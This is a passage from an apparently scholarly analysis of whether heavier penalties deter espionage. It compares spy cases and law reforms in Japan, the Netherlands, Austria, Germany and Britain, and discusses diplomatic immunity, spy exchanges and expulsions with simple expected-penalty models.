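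The police figures do not show the same fall. Police recorded 11 overseas leaks of core technology in 2024 alone, according to Asia Economy's *Police Record 'Highest Ever Arrests' for Overseas Technology Leaks*. If both counts measured the same thing, that would leave only three leaks for the other two and a half years. The agencies must be counting differently, perhaps because one dates a leak to when it happened and the other to when police solved the case.

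## Japan and Western Europe as places with light penalties

Japan and several West European countries kept their penalties low for decades, while Taiwan and South Korea raised theirs sharply. Yet Japanese and West European industries and governments had many secrets worth stealing. Tokyo became known as a spy paradise and Vienna as a capital of espionage, and critics often blamed weak laws. If the critics were right, spies should have favoured such places over countries with harsher laws, and tougher laws should have driven some spies away.

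A law can be weak because it threatens only short sentences or because it does not cover what spies do. In Becker's model, short sentences lower *F*, while gaps in coverage lower *p* because police cannot arrest anyone for legal conduct.

### Levchenko and the missing Japanese offence

Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major, worked in Tokyo from 1975 under cover as a magazine correspondent. He defected to the United States in October 1979 and later told a congressional committee that the KGB had about 200 Japanese agents and contacts. Japanese police found his account broadly credible, but nobody he named stood trial. A Soviet court sentenced Levchenko himself to death in his absence.

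His account shows how freely the KGB worked in Tokyo, but it is less informative about stolen technology because he dealt mainly with journalists and politicians.

Japan had no general law against espionage. It had repealed its wartime secrecy laws after its defeat in 1945, so prosecutors had to charge some other offence, such as theft or an official's breach of the duty of secrecy. That breach carried at most a year in prison. A 1954 law did allow up to ten years for leaking secrets about defence equipment supplied by the United States. In 1985 the ruling party proposed an anti-espionage bill with a maximum penalty of death, but dropped it the same year after strong opposition from other parties, lawyers and journalists.

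Japan was known as an easy place to spy before its penalties became light. In *Will Japan finally shed its reputation as a spy paradise?* (The Straits Times, 2026), James D. J. Brown recalls that Richard Sorge, who ran a Soviet spy ring in Tokyo from 1933 to 1941, compared the country to a crab, with a hard shell and a soft inside. Brown attributes the softness to loose limits on sharing information and a reliance on personal relationships. Sorge operated under some of the harshest secrecy laws Japan has had, and was hanged in 1944. If secrets were easy to get in Tokyo then, the lighter penalties that came later cannot fully explain Japan's appeal to spies.

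### The Toshiba and Kongsberg machines

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for about $17 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes at once, which let them carve large propeller blades with smooth, exact curves. A poorly shaped propeller creates bubbles that collapse noisily, and Western navies tracked Soviet submarines by listening for that noise.

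CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies agreed on export restrictions, barred the sale of such machines to the Soviet bloc. Toshiba Machine got round the ban by telling Japanese officials that it was exporting a simpler model.

The machines reached a Leningrad shipyard in 1982 and 1983. CoCom learned of them only in December 1985, when Kazuo Kumagai, a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal, wrote to it. Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and police made no arrests until May 1987. By then the three-year limit for prosecuting the original exports had passed, so the court could consider only later, related shipments. In March 1988 it gave two managers suspended sentences of a year or less and fined the company 2 million yen (about $16,000), less than a thousandth of the contract price.

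The commercial penalties were much heavier than the courts' penalties. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned in 1987. The next year the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years and barred the parent companies from American government contracts. Trade restrictions also did more damage to Jinhua than any court did.

It is uncertain how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. Quieter Soviet submarines were already at sea in the late 1970s, before the first delivery. John Walker's spying had probably shown Moscow how easily the Americans could hear its older submarines. American officials who wanted stricter export controls had reason to stress the damage, as they had with Line X.

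Japan raised the maximum prison term for illegal exports from three years to five in 1987. Under Japanese procedure, the higher maximum also gave prosecutors five years instead of three to bring charges. If that limit had applied earlier, they could still have charged the managers over the original machines, so the higher maximum would have made punishment more certain as well as more severe.

### Russian contacts who went home

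Japanese police did catch people who supplied information to Russian officials. The officials themselves left the country without standing trial.

| Case became public | Japanese source | Information | Russian contact | Result for the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Shigehiro Hagisaki, naval officer | Defence documents | Naval attaché | 10 months in prison |
| 2005 | Employee of a Toshiba subsidiary | Semiconductor data | Trade official | No trial |
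| 2006 | Nikon researcher | Optical component | Trade official | No trial |
| 2020 | SoftBank employee | Data from the telephone company | Trade officials | Suspended sentence |

The Toshiba employee reportedly received about 1 million yen (roughly $9,000). If he weighed the risks as Becker's model assumes, he must have valued his expected penalty at less than that. William Bell, who faced far heavier American penalties, received about 12 times as much for his radar reports. Japan's lighter penalties may explain the lower payment, but Bell's secrets were probably worth much more, and the Toshiba employee may not have thought of himself as a spy.

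### Japan's new laws and their critics

Japan's parliament passed a stronger secrets law in December 2013. Ministries can designate secrets about defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism, and anyone with authorised access who leaks one faces up to ten years in prison. The law does not cover ordinary company secrets, so it would not have applied to the Toshiba employee's chip data. Since May 2025, another law has allowed the government to designate sensitive economic information and vet the employees who handle it. Leaking that information carries a maximum sentence of five years.

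Japan's trade-secret law covers company secrets, but the country's courts can still be lenient. In February 2025 a Tokyo court convicted a Chinese researcher at a national institute who had emailed data on fluorine compounds to a company in China. The court suspended the sentence of two and a half years.

Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, promised wider reforms. In July 2026 her government launched Japan's first centralised intelligence body since the Second World War. Some people feared that Japan was departing from its pacifist ideals, while others thought its security weaknesses made the change necessary (Yeung and Asada, 2026, *Japan is launching its first centralized intelligence agency since WWII. Here’s why*).

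On 26 October officials showed an expert panel plans for a law that would make people and organisations disclose work they do for foreign governments, according to News On Japan's *Japan Plans New Laws to Strengthen Intelligence Capabilities*. *Japan Mulling Registration System for Foreign Agents* (2026) reported that the government was still considering the proposed register a week later. The register could close part of the legal gap that Levchenko's contacts had benefited from, as it would allow charges like the one against Chi Mak for failing to register as a Chinese agent.

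Lawyers and journalists have opposed broad anti-espionage laws since the 1985 bill. They argue that a vague definition of spying could catch reporters, academics and whistleblowers, and they remember how wartime governments used secrecy laws against ordinary people. Some also argue that existing laws cover the most serious leaks. The cases involving trade officials weaken that argument, since two of the four sources never went to court. But prosecutors decided not to charge those two, and a new offence would not by itself make prosecutors less cautious.

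Solano (2026), in *Japoniak baimenik gabeko entzuketak hasi ditu*, reports that Japan's intelligence reform would let agencies intercept private communications without a judge's prior approval. Takaichi said in July that the reforms would include appropriate protections for freedom and human rights. Interception would probably raise a spy's chance of capture more than a longer sentence would, but it would also affect many people who have no contact with foreign officials.

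### A. Q. Khan's departure from the Netherlands

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm in 1972. The firm worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. These cylinders spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards. The gas near the centre is left with more of the lighter atoms needed for reactors and bombs.

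In late 1974, a few months after India tested a nuclear device, Khan spent 16 days at the enrichment plant in Almelo translating German centrifuge documents. Frits Veerman, a colleague, saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and reported his suspicions. The firm moved Khan to less sensitive work in October 1975. That December he went to Pakistan on holiday and never returned to his job.

Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the authorities had wanted to arrest Khan in 1975, but that the CIA asked them to let him go so that it could follow him. This account rests on one politician's memory of events thirty years earlier. If it is right, the length of Dutch sentences had nothing to do with Khan's escape.

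Dutch prosecutors eventually charged Khan with trying to obtain more secrets, because he had written from Pakistan to ask former colleagues technical questions. An Amsterdam court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because the authorities had not properly delivered the summons, and prosecutors did not retry him.

By then Pakistan was enriching uranium in centrifuges based on the designs Khan had taken, and his network went on to supply Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Dutch could not have enforced a sentence of any length while Pakistan protected him. Their best chance of stopping him was in 1975, when Veerman spoke up and Khan was still in Amsterdam.

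### ASML and the Dutch law of 2025

Fifty years later the Netherlands had another technology that foreign states badly wanted. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for sending technical information about chip production to someone in Russia. He had worked for ASML and the chipmaker NXP. The case was based on sanctions against Russia, because the files belonged to companies and were not state secrets.

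An espionage law that took effect in May 2025 would suit such a case better. It covers passing on sensitive information that is not a state secret, and other harmful acts for a foreign government. The normal maximum sentence is eight years in prison. The engineer acted before the law took effect.

Stolen technology can benefit a competitor for years. IO+'s *Industrial espionage* (2026) reports that a former Philips engineer copied CT scanner blueprints in 2017 and passed them to Guoli, a Chinese competitor. Nine years later, Guoli was still using the data to make X-ray tubes.

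### Why Austria punished only spying against Austria

The Austrian criminal code punishes anyone who runs or supports a secret intelligence service "to the detriment of the Republic of Austria". JUSLINE's *§ 256 StGB Geheimer Nachrichtendienst zum Nachteil Österreichs* (2025) gives the penalty as six months to five years in prison. This offence generally did not cover a Russian officer in Vienna who spied on the United Nations or another country's embassy. The code also bans running a military intelligence service for a foreign power, but the maximum sentence is only two years.

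The most likely reason for such a narrow law is Austria's position in the Cold War. Soviet, American, British and French forces occupied the country until 1955, when it became neutral. Prosecuting one bloc's spies for spying on the other would have looked like taking sides, and Austria wanted Vienna to be a place where both blocs could talk. The arrangement also suited the intelligence services. From the late 1970s John Walker repeatedly handed American naval secrets to KGB officers in Vienna, where he risked far less than he would have in the United States.

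Austria punished people who stole from companies there, but lightly. In 2011 a court sent an engineer to prison for a year after he sold an American company's wind-turbine software to Sinovel, a Chinese manufacturer.

#### The case of Egisto Ott

The case of Egisto Ott, a former chief inspector in Austria's domestic intelligence agency, increased pressure for reform. Ott was convicted after a nine-year investigation (Földvári, 2026, *Kilenc év nyomozás kellett a pandúrból lett osztrák kém elítéléséhez*). His contact was Jan Marsalek, a fugitive Austrian businessman whom Western investigators have linked to Russian intelligence.

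In May 2026 a Vienna court sentenced Ott to four years and one month for espionage, abuse of office and other offences. News.at's *Weitere Anklage gegen Egisto Ott* (2026) reports that he appealed the verdict and prosecutors appealed the sentence. His former superior, Martin Weiss, also faces charges but lives in Dubai, where the Austrian courts have been unable to reach him.

#### The 2026 draft

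The government presented a new espionage law on 11 November 2026, after a similar plan in 2024 had come to nothing. Negotiations between ministries had also held up the new version, as Heute's *Trotz Spionage-Warnung* (2026) reported. ABC News' *Austria tightens laws against spying to protect the international organizations it hosts* sets out the main changes:

- The maximum sentence for spying against Austria would rise from five years to ten.
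- Spying on the EU or on international organisations would become an offence, with a maximum of five years.
- Recruiting an agent, and agreeing to become one, would be explicit offences.

The proposed law would also make sabotage for a foreign power an offence, according to a governing party's statement in APA-OTS's *SPÖ-Köllner* (2026). Parliament still has to approve it.

The new offence of spying on international organisations will probably matter more than the doubling of the maximum sentence from five years to ten. Spies who ignored the old maximum may well ignore the new one. But someone who spied on a UN agency previously had little to fear from Austrian law, so the new offence would raise the expected penalty from almost nothing and give police a reason to open a case.

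The ban on becoming an agent targets "throwaway agents", whom foreign services hire for a single job such as photographing a building. In News.at's *Regierung verschärft Spionagegesetz* (2026), Jörg Leichtfried, the state secretary responsible for domestic intelligence, said they often don't know why they are doing the job or for whom. A penalty for espionage can hardly deter people who don't realise they are spying, though publicity about the new offence might help some of them realise it.

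Another draft, published in May, would extend the rules for classified information to outsiders who receive it (oesterreich.gv.at, 2026). This may do more to protect secrets in the first place.

### German sentences and surveillance powers

Germany's basic offence of working for a foreign intelligence service carried anything from a fine to five years in prison, although the maximum for especially serious cases was ten. Courts have mostly stayed in the lower half of that range:

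| Defendant and year of sentence | Conduct | For | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilnur N., 2022 | Passed on aerospace research from a Bavarian university | Russia | 1 year, suspended |
| Thomas H., 2024 | Offered documents from the army's procurement office | Russia | 3½ years |
| Jian G., 2025 | Passed on European Parliament documents while working for a member | China | 4 years 9 months |
| Yaqi X., 2025 | Supplied data on flights and military cargo at Leipzig airport | China | 1 year 9 months, suspended |

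In May 2024, a Düsseldorf court sentenced Thomas H., an army officer who had offered his services to Russian diplomats. Dietrich and Gärditz, two scholars of German intelligence law, cite the judgment in their introduction to a book on espionage. His sentence looks light beside the 13 years and two months that an English court gave David Smith in 2023. Smith, a guard at the British embassy in Berlin, had also volunteered to Russia, and Germany extradited him. Both men approached the Russians in Germany, so their sentences depended less on where they spied than on which country they betrayed. A spy in Germany who looked only at German sentences could therefore badly misjudge the risk.

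In January 2026 the German parliament's legal affairs committee recommended a standard sentencing range of six months to ten years. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) also proposes a new offence of committing a crime in Germany on a foreign state's orders, with a maximum sentence of five years. The Greens objected that the new offence would punish only acts that were already crimes.

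Simon Henrichs (2026), a federal prosecutor, supported the longer sentences in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*, arguing that the old sentencing range was no longer adequate given the growing danger from espionage. He mentioned general deterrence as one possible reason for raising a penalty, but offered no evidence that longer sentences would deter spies.

His stronger argument was that spies work secretly and professionally, so prosecutors cannot prove their offences without covert measures. The committee's version would extend secret searches of a suspect's computer from especially serious espionage cases to ordinary ones. It would do the same for access to stored telephone and internet records, as Henrichs had requested. The German reform would therefore raise both the chance of capture and the sentence, much as Japan's export law did in 1987. If spying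 later fell, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible, as in South Korea.

In *Drucksache 559/25 (Beschluss)* (2025), Germany's upper house proposed treating a break-in to a protected computer system as an especially serious form of the offence. The committee instead removed the "especially serious" category, because the new standard sentencing range already reached ten years.

### Britain's wider offences

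Britain's penalties had been heavier than those of its neighbours since the 1960s, but its law was out of date. The Official Secrets Act of 1911 required prosecutors to show that information could be useful to an "enemy". In September 2025 prosecutors dropped charges against two men accused of spying for China because they could not get the evidence needed to show that China was a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offences. Both men denied the charges.

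The National Security Act 2023 refers to a "foreign power" instead. It sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for giving protected information to a foreign power and 14 years for stealing trade secrets on its behalf. The two men's alleged conduct came before the Act, so prosecutors could not use it. The older law allowed a sentence of 14 years, but prosecutors could no longer prove one of the terms it required.

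Courts have imposed heavy sentences under the new Act. In October 2025 a judge sentenced Dylan Earl to 17 years for organising an arson attack on a London warehouse that held goods for Ukraine. The Russian mercenary group Wagner had recruited him online.

### Other reasons why spies gather

Vienna's international organisations, rather than Austria's weak laws, may explain why spies operate there. The city hosts more than 40 of them, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Any intelligence service interested in nuclear technology would want sources there regardless of Austrian law.

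Switzerland's experience suggests that closing Austria's legal gap will not rid Vienna of spies. The Swiss criminal code has long covered military spying on Swiss soil against other states, yet Swiss intelligence regularly describes Geneva, another UN city, as a centre of foreign espionage. Swiss penalties are not high, however, so the comparison does not rule out an effect from short sentences.

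Valuable industry explains the Dutch and Japanese cases better than light penalties do. Khan went to the Netherlands for work, and the centrifuges he learned about there existed in very few other places. ASML's machines are rarer still. *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference* (James, 2026) describes a study that ranked chips above shipping and aerospace as a target and recommended stricter staff vetting. The clearest evidence comes from the United States, where far heavier penalties did not keep foreign services away from stealth aircraft and submarines.

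The effects of thin or poorly run counterintelligence are harder to separate from those of weak law, because governments that neglect one often neglect the other. In Austria, allied services became reluctant to share information with the domestic intelligence agency after police raided it in 2018 on suspicions that mostly came to nothing. The government replaced the agency in 2021. A Russian officer choosing where to meet an agent would have had good reason to consider the allies' reluctance, since their tips are one of the main ways spies are caught.

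Open travel is the weakest of these explanations. A spy based in Vienna can now drive to Germany or Italy without routine passport checks, but the city was already a favourite meeting place for spies when the Iron Curtain was an hour's drive to the east. Tokyo also became known for spying, even though Japan has no land borders.

There is still some room for penalties. Suppose that an agent thinks the chance of capture is 2 per cent and considers the penalty as bad as losing €1 million. The least he should accept is

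0.02 × €1,000,000 = €20,000.

Doubling the penalty raises his price from €20,000 to €40,000. A trader selling minor company data might lose interest, but the increase would hardly matter to a state that wants the design of a chip-making machine. Keeping the original penalty but raising the chance of capture from 2 to 20 per cent would raise his price to €200,000. It would also threaten the officer's whole network, and the officer cannot remove that threat by paying more.

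### Whether spying moved or fell

There is little sign that espionage moved away from Japan when its laws changed, as some of it should have if penalties determined where spies worked. Russian trade officials were still collecting information from the SoftBank employee several years after the 2013 secrets law took effect, though that law did not cover his company's data.

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, said in October 2025 that the number of people MI5 was investigating over threats from foreign states had grown by 35 per cent in a year. The number rose even though the new Act had by then been in force for almost two years. But the Act also made more kinds of conduct illegal, so some of the increase may reflect the wider law and closer attention rather than more spying.

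The Dutch law is too recent to judge. Russian services now use more throwaway agents across Europe, but the mass expulsions of their officers since 2018 explain that shift better than any change in sentencing. Jobs like Earl's are easy to arrange online from another country. In August 2026 a German court convicted a Ukrainian over links to a Russian sabotage plot (Euronews, *Ukrainian national convicted by German court over links to Russian sabotage plot*, 2026).

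Austria's one visible reduction in espionage came before the new penalties. Between March 2025 and November 2026 the government refused visas to 63 would-be diplomats and expelled eight Russians. Three of the eight were expelled over satellite espionage, according to krone.at's *Russen in Wien bei Satellitenspionage ertappt* (2026). The Russian embassy also took down three of the antenna installations on its buildings. Such equipment can collect information without a local agent whom a court could punish, and the maximum sentence for spying against Austria was still five years when the embassy removed it.

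## Expulsions, immunity and spy swaps

A government that catches a foreign diplomat stealing secrets can usually only expel him. Under Article 29 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host state may not arrest a diplomat, and under Article 31 its courts may not try him for any crime. Diplomats' families and the embassy's foreign clerks and technicians are also protected from criminal trial. Article 41 requires all of them to obey local law, but the host cannot enforce that duty in court.

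Only the sending state can waive a diplomat's immunity. Riehle (2023), in *Soviet and Russian Diplomatic Expulsions*, writes that governments have occasionally done so after an extreme crime, such as killing someone with a car, but never for espionage. The sending state could also try the diplomat at home, where his immunity does not apply, but it has no reason to prosecute an intelligence officer for following its orders.

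However, the host can declare a diplomat persona non grata at any time, even before he arrives, without giving a reason. If his government does not recall him, the host can stop recognising him as a member of the embassy, and his immunity ends once he has had reasonable time to leave. Article 11 also lets the host limit the size of an embassy, which affects how long an expulsion hurts an intelligence service.

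Governments accept these limits because their own diplomats depend on them. In *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, the legal scholar Eileen Denza attributes the treaty's success partly to reciprocity. If Britain jailed a Russian diplomat for spying, it could expect Russia to jail a British one.

### Officers without diplomatic cover

An officer who poses as a businessman, a student or a journalist has no diplomatic immunity. Neither do "illegals", who live abroad under false identities and avoid their country's embassy. Both attract less attention than embassy officials, but they can go to prison.

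Some officers' immunity has been disputed. In 1983 the FBI arrested Penyu Kostadinov, who worked at Bulgaria's trade office in New York, and a trial judge decided that he was immune. An appeals court ruled the next year that he was not.

Even when a court could punish an officer, the government sometimes preferred to expel him. Valentin Gubitchev, the Soviet contact of the Justice Department analyst Judith Coplon, was a United Nations employee without immunity. In 1950 an American court sentenced him to 15 years in prison, then suspended the sentence so that he could leave the country.

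### Exchanges since 1962

Officers who did go to prison were often released early as part of an exchange. The table gives the time between arrest and exchange, some of which Zehe spent on bail.

| Prisoner and year of exchange | Sentence | Time from arrest to exchange | Released in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudolf Abel, 1962 | 30 years | About 4 years 8 months | An American pilot and an American student |
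| Gordon Lonsdale, 1964 | 25 years | About 3 years 3 months | Greville Wynne |
| Alfred Zehe, 1985 | 8 years | About 19 months | About 25 people, for him and three others |
| Ten Russian agents, 2010 | Time served | 12 days | Four prisoners in Russia |
| Vadim Krasikov, 2024 | Life | Almost 5 years | 16 people, for him and seven others |
| Xu Yanjun, 2024 | 20 years | About 6 years 8 months | Three Americans, for him and two others |

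Rudolf Abel was a Soviet spy who worked in New York without diplomatic cover. At his sentencing in 1957, his lawyer, James Donovan, argued against execution partly because the United States might one day want to trade him for an American. In 1962 it traded him for Francis Gary Powers, a pilot whose spy plane the Soviets had shot down. East Germany released Frederic Pryor, an American student, the same day.

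Britain exchanged Lonsdale, who had run the Portland spy ring, for Wynne, the businessman who had helped Oleg Penkovsky reach Western intelligence. Zehe, an East German physicist, crossed to the East in June 1985 with the Polish officer Marian Zacharski, Kostadinov and a courier.

In 2010 the FBI arrested ten members of a Russian network, most of whom had lived in the United States for years under false identities. They pleaded guilty to acting as unregistered foreign agents, an offence with a maximum sentence of five years, and flew to Vienna the next day for a prisoner exchange.

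The August 2024 prisoner exchange was the largest since the Cold War. Germany released Krasikov, whom a Berlin court had convicted of a murder ordered by the Russian state. Slovenia released Artem and Anna Dultsev, two spies without diplomatic cover who had posed as an Argentine couple. They had pleaded guilty the day before and were sentenced to the roughly 19 months they had already spent in custody.

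### Xu Yanjun

Xu's job at China's Ministry of State Security was to obtain foreign aviation technology. He usually worked from China, beyond the reach of American courts. The appeal ruling in *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024) describes how he and his colleagues invited aviation experts to give paid talks in China. Before each visit, Xu told Chinese aviation experts which technology he wanted. They then met the visitors and afterwards assessed the value of what they had learned. While the visitors were at dinner, Xu's colleagues hacked or copied the computers in their hotel rooms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

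In March 2017 a man who said he worked for a university in Nanjing contacted David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation, through LinkedIn. Zheng specialised in the company's composite fan blades, which no competitor had managed to copy. Before travelling to give a talk, he downloaded five restricted training documents without permission. He gave the talk, met Xu, who was using a false name, and received $3,500.

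FBI agents interviewed Zheng that November, and he agreed to cooperate in return for not being prosecuted. Messages in his name then offered Xu more help. In January 2018 Xu asked for design information and received a two-page, GE-approved document with a warning about proprietary information. He then asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work computer.

The FBI still had to get Xu out of China. Zheng told Xu that he could not visit China because GE was sending him to Europe that spring. Xu agreed to meet in Belgium, where police arrested him on 1 April 2018. He was carrying blank memory cards and $7,000 in envelopes, and investigators also found photographs of Zheng's family. Someone remotely wiped one of the four phones that police had taken from Xu and a colleague.

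Belgium extradited Xu that October, making him the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States to stand trial. A jury convicted him on all four counts in November 2021.

#### Twenty years on paper

Xu's sentence depended partly on how much he intended GE to lose. Probation officials used the cost of developing an engine, which GE put at $107 million. The judge instead assumed that a Chinese competitor would take 1 per cent of GE's commercial engine business for one year. That gave a loss of about $50 million and a recommended sentence of 210 to 262 months.

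In November 2022 the judge sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison, the 15-year maximum for economic espionage plus five years for trade secret theft. Xu objected that Hanjuan Jin and others had received far shorter sentences under the Economic Espionage Act. The appeals court replied in July 2024 that those defendants were company insiders, whereas Xu had used professional methods to target foreign companies for five years.

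When Xu was sentenced, the US attorney in Cincinnati predicted that he would "spend decades in federal prison", but he left prison two years later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024) shows that President Biden reduced his sentence to time served on condition that he leave the United States and not return. PolitiFact (2024) dates the grant to 22 November.

Five days later the White House announced that China had released three Americans. *China releases 3 Americans imprisoned for years as US returns 4 people* (Tucker, Madhani and Lee, 2024) identifies them as Mark Swidan, who faced a death sentence on drug charges, and Kai Li and John Leung, whom China had imprisoned for espionage. The next day Beijing said that three of its citizens and a fugitive it had been seeking had returned, but it did not name them.

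The Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal* reports that the White House later acknowledged granting clemency to Xu, Ji Chaoqun and Jin Shanlin as part of the deal. Jin, a doctoral student in Texas, had been convicted of possessing child pornography, according to *Posts Wrongly Conflate U.S.-China Prisoner Swap with Biden's Recent Pardons* (2024).

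Ji was Xu's agent. While studying in Chicago, he gathered background information on people Xu might recruit, and he later joined the US Army. According to his U.S. Department of Justice clemency warrant, he was arrested in September 2018 and sentenced to eight years. He served about three-quarters of his sentence, while Xu, the officer who directed him, served a third of his.

### What swaps do to the expected penalty

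Suppose that a captured officer faces a sentence of *F* years, but has a probability *w* of going home in an exchange after *f* years. His expected time in prison is

(1 − *w*) × *F* + *w* × *f*.

Xu's full sentence, *F*, was 20 years, and the time he served before his exchange, *f*, was about 6.6 years. With those figures, an officer who thinks an exchange is 90 per cent likely should expect about eight years in prison. Doubling the sentence to 40 years would raise that to only about ten. A long sentence may still help the government that imposes it, because the other side should offer more for a prisoner who would otherwise serve decades.

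Citizens who betray their own country gain much less from spy swaps than intelligence officers do. Moscow never got Aldrich Ames or Robert Hanssen out of an American prison. Swaps therefore widen the difference in risk between officers and the agents they recruit.

#### Hostages

Critics argue that exchanges reward governments for arresting people to trade. In August 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet officer at the United Nations who had no immunity. A week later the KGB arrested Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist in Moscow. Both men were free to go home by the end of September.

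Britain had faced the same pressure, though it built more slowly. In 1965 a Soviet court imprisoned Gerald Brooke, a British lecturer who had smuggled in anti-Soviet leaflets. Britain resisted a trade for several years, until the Soviet authorities threatened him with new charges. In 1969 Britain agreed to release Helen and Peter Kroger, members of the Portland spy ring, in exchange. They had served less than nine years of their 20-year sentences.

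Russia's arrest of the American reporter Evan Gershkovich in March 2023 also fits the pattern. Russia accused him of spying, which he and his employer denied, and in 2024 Vladimir Putin hinted that he wanted Krasikov in return.

The Chinese exchange is weaker evidence. China detained Swidan in 2012 and Li in 2016, before Xu's arrest, so it cannot have taken either man to get Xu back. It detained Leung in 2021, after Xu's extradition, but The New York Times reported that one of the three Americans had been an FBI informant, so China may have had an ordinary counterintelligence reason to arrest at least one of them.

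#### Getting one's own people back

The case for swaps is that governments also need to protect people who take risks for them. An officer going abroad without immunity, or a foreigner thinking of helping the CIA, has more reason to take the risk if the government has won the release of others. Two of the four men Russia freed in 2010, Sergei Skripal and Alexander Zaporozhsky, were former intelligence officers serving long sentences for helping the West.

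Exchanges have not reliably protected the most valuable agents. The Soviet Union traded Wynne but shot Penkovsky, and Dmitri Polyakov was already dead when President Reagan asked for him. Agents who were exchanged were not always safe afterwards either. In March 2018 Russian military intelligence officers poisoned Skripal with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England.

Trading a professional spy for a journalist gives the government that arrested the journalist a clear incentive to arrest another. Exchanging spies for spies avoids some of this danger, but it is possible only when each government holds spies the other wants. Refusing every exchange would leave people in prison who could have been freed, and it would not stop a government from making arrests for other reasons.

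### Britain's expulsions of 1971

Since courts cannot try diplomats, expulsion is mainly a form of incapacitation. Riehle counts more than 1,500 Soviet officials expelled by at least 79 countries between 1946 and 1991, most of them intelligence officers. He breaks the threat from a service into three parts:

threat = intent × capability × opportunity.

Expulsion reduces the opportunity to spy, because expelled officers can no longer meet their agents or use the embassy's listening equipment. It does not change what the foreign government wants, and the effect fades if its intelligence service can send replacements.

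In September 1971 Britain expelled 90 Soviet officials and barred another 15 from returning, in Operation Foot. The expulsions came three weeks after the KGB officer Oleg Lyalin defected, although the CIA thought Britain had planned them months earlier. Christopher Andrew, who wrote MI5's authorised history, judges that Foot made Britain a hard target for the first time (Andrew, in *The later Cold War*). Moscow stopped using most of its agents there for several years and asked its East European and Cuban allies to fill the gap.

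The effect lasted partly because Britain also restricted replacements. When Britain expelled another diplomat in 1981, the Soviet Union could not send a successor, according to *Expulsion of Soviet Representatives from Foreign Countries 1970-81*, an American government list. By then the Soviet Union had 46 diplomats in London, the same number that Britain had in Moscow.

The operation still missed Geoffrey Prime, probably the KGB's most important British agent of the 1970s. His Soviet contacts had recruited him in Berlin and always met him outside Britain. According to the Military Intelligence Museum, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who served in London in the 1980s while working for Britain, later wrote that the KGB never recovered there. But Andrew describes a limited recovery, in which the KGB apparently had most success stealing science and technology.

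Soviet intelligence was better able to recover from other expulsions. Two KGB officers who defected in 1991 revealed that the service had replaced the technology collectors it lost in the Farewell expulsions of 1983. At least 17 expelled Soviet officers later turned up in another country, and some went to East Berlin, where they could cross into West Germany.

### The European expulsions of 2018 and 2022

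After the attack on Skripal, about 30 countries expelled nearly 150 Russian officials. After Russia invaded Ukraine, 29 countries expelled nearly 500 Russians within six weeks, and the total passed 700 over the following year.

In July 2022 Richard Moore, then head of MI6, estimated that the loss of more than 400 officers had halved Russia's ability to spy in Europe. Nobody outside the intelligence services can check his estimate, and Moore had reason to present the expulsions as a success. But his claim is plausible for spying that needs an officer nearby. In November 2022 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said Britain had refused more than 100 Russian diplomatic visas since 2018, which prevented Moscow from simply sending new officers.

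The expulsions were a poor deterrent to technology theft because governments were responding to a poisoning and an invasion. Russia could not have avoided the expulsions by stealing fewer secrets.

In October 2024 McCallum said Russia had turned to criminals and private operatives for some of its work after losing so many officers. He added that these proxies were less professional and easier to act against because they lacked diplomatic immunity. British courts have since imprisoned a group of Bulgarians who carried out surveillance across Europe for Russia. Their leader, Orlin Roussev, received ten years and eight months, but Jan Marsalek, who gave him instructions, remained at large.

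Proxies can follow a journalist or burn down a warehouse, but they are less suited to recruiting an engineer and guiding him for years. The expulsions may therefore have done more lasting damage to technology collection than to sabotage. Moscow can still meet agents in third countries, as it did with Prime, or steal files by hacking.

### Why governments leave some spies alone

Expulsion has a drawback, because Moscow almost always expels an equal number of people in return. Governments may also tolerate spying to protect trade and other cooperation. *Spies in a Barrel* (Bin Oslan and Johnson, 2024), a draft of an article later published in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, sets out a formal model of that choice.

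Two states each have an intelligence officer, who chooses how aggressively to spy in the other. His effort, *x*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures both the damage he does and the chance that the target government notices. A government that notices can expose the spying, which ends normal relations and all spying by both sides. Or it can ignore the spying and receive a benefit *α*, also between 0 and 1, from keeping relations friendly. Both sides value each future period at a fraction *δ* of the one before. The most spying a government will tolerate is

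*x\** = *α*(1 − *δ*) / [*δ*(1 − *α*)].

If *δ* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.5, the government tolerates an effort of about 0.11. If friendly relations are worth 0.8, it tolerates 0.44, four times as much. Friendly governments should therefore keep more of each other's secrets from the public than hostile ones do.

The officer stays below the limit only if many years of modest spying are worth more to him than one big theft, after which the game ends. The model gives that theft a value of 1, so restraint requires

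*x\** / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 1.

With *δ* at 0.9, the left side is 1.11 when *α* is 0.5 and 0.74 when *α* is 0.4, and in the second case he takes everything he can. A secret worth far more than routine intelligence, such as a stealth design, should also break the arrangement, because it raises the value of the single theft.

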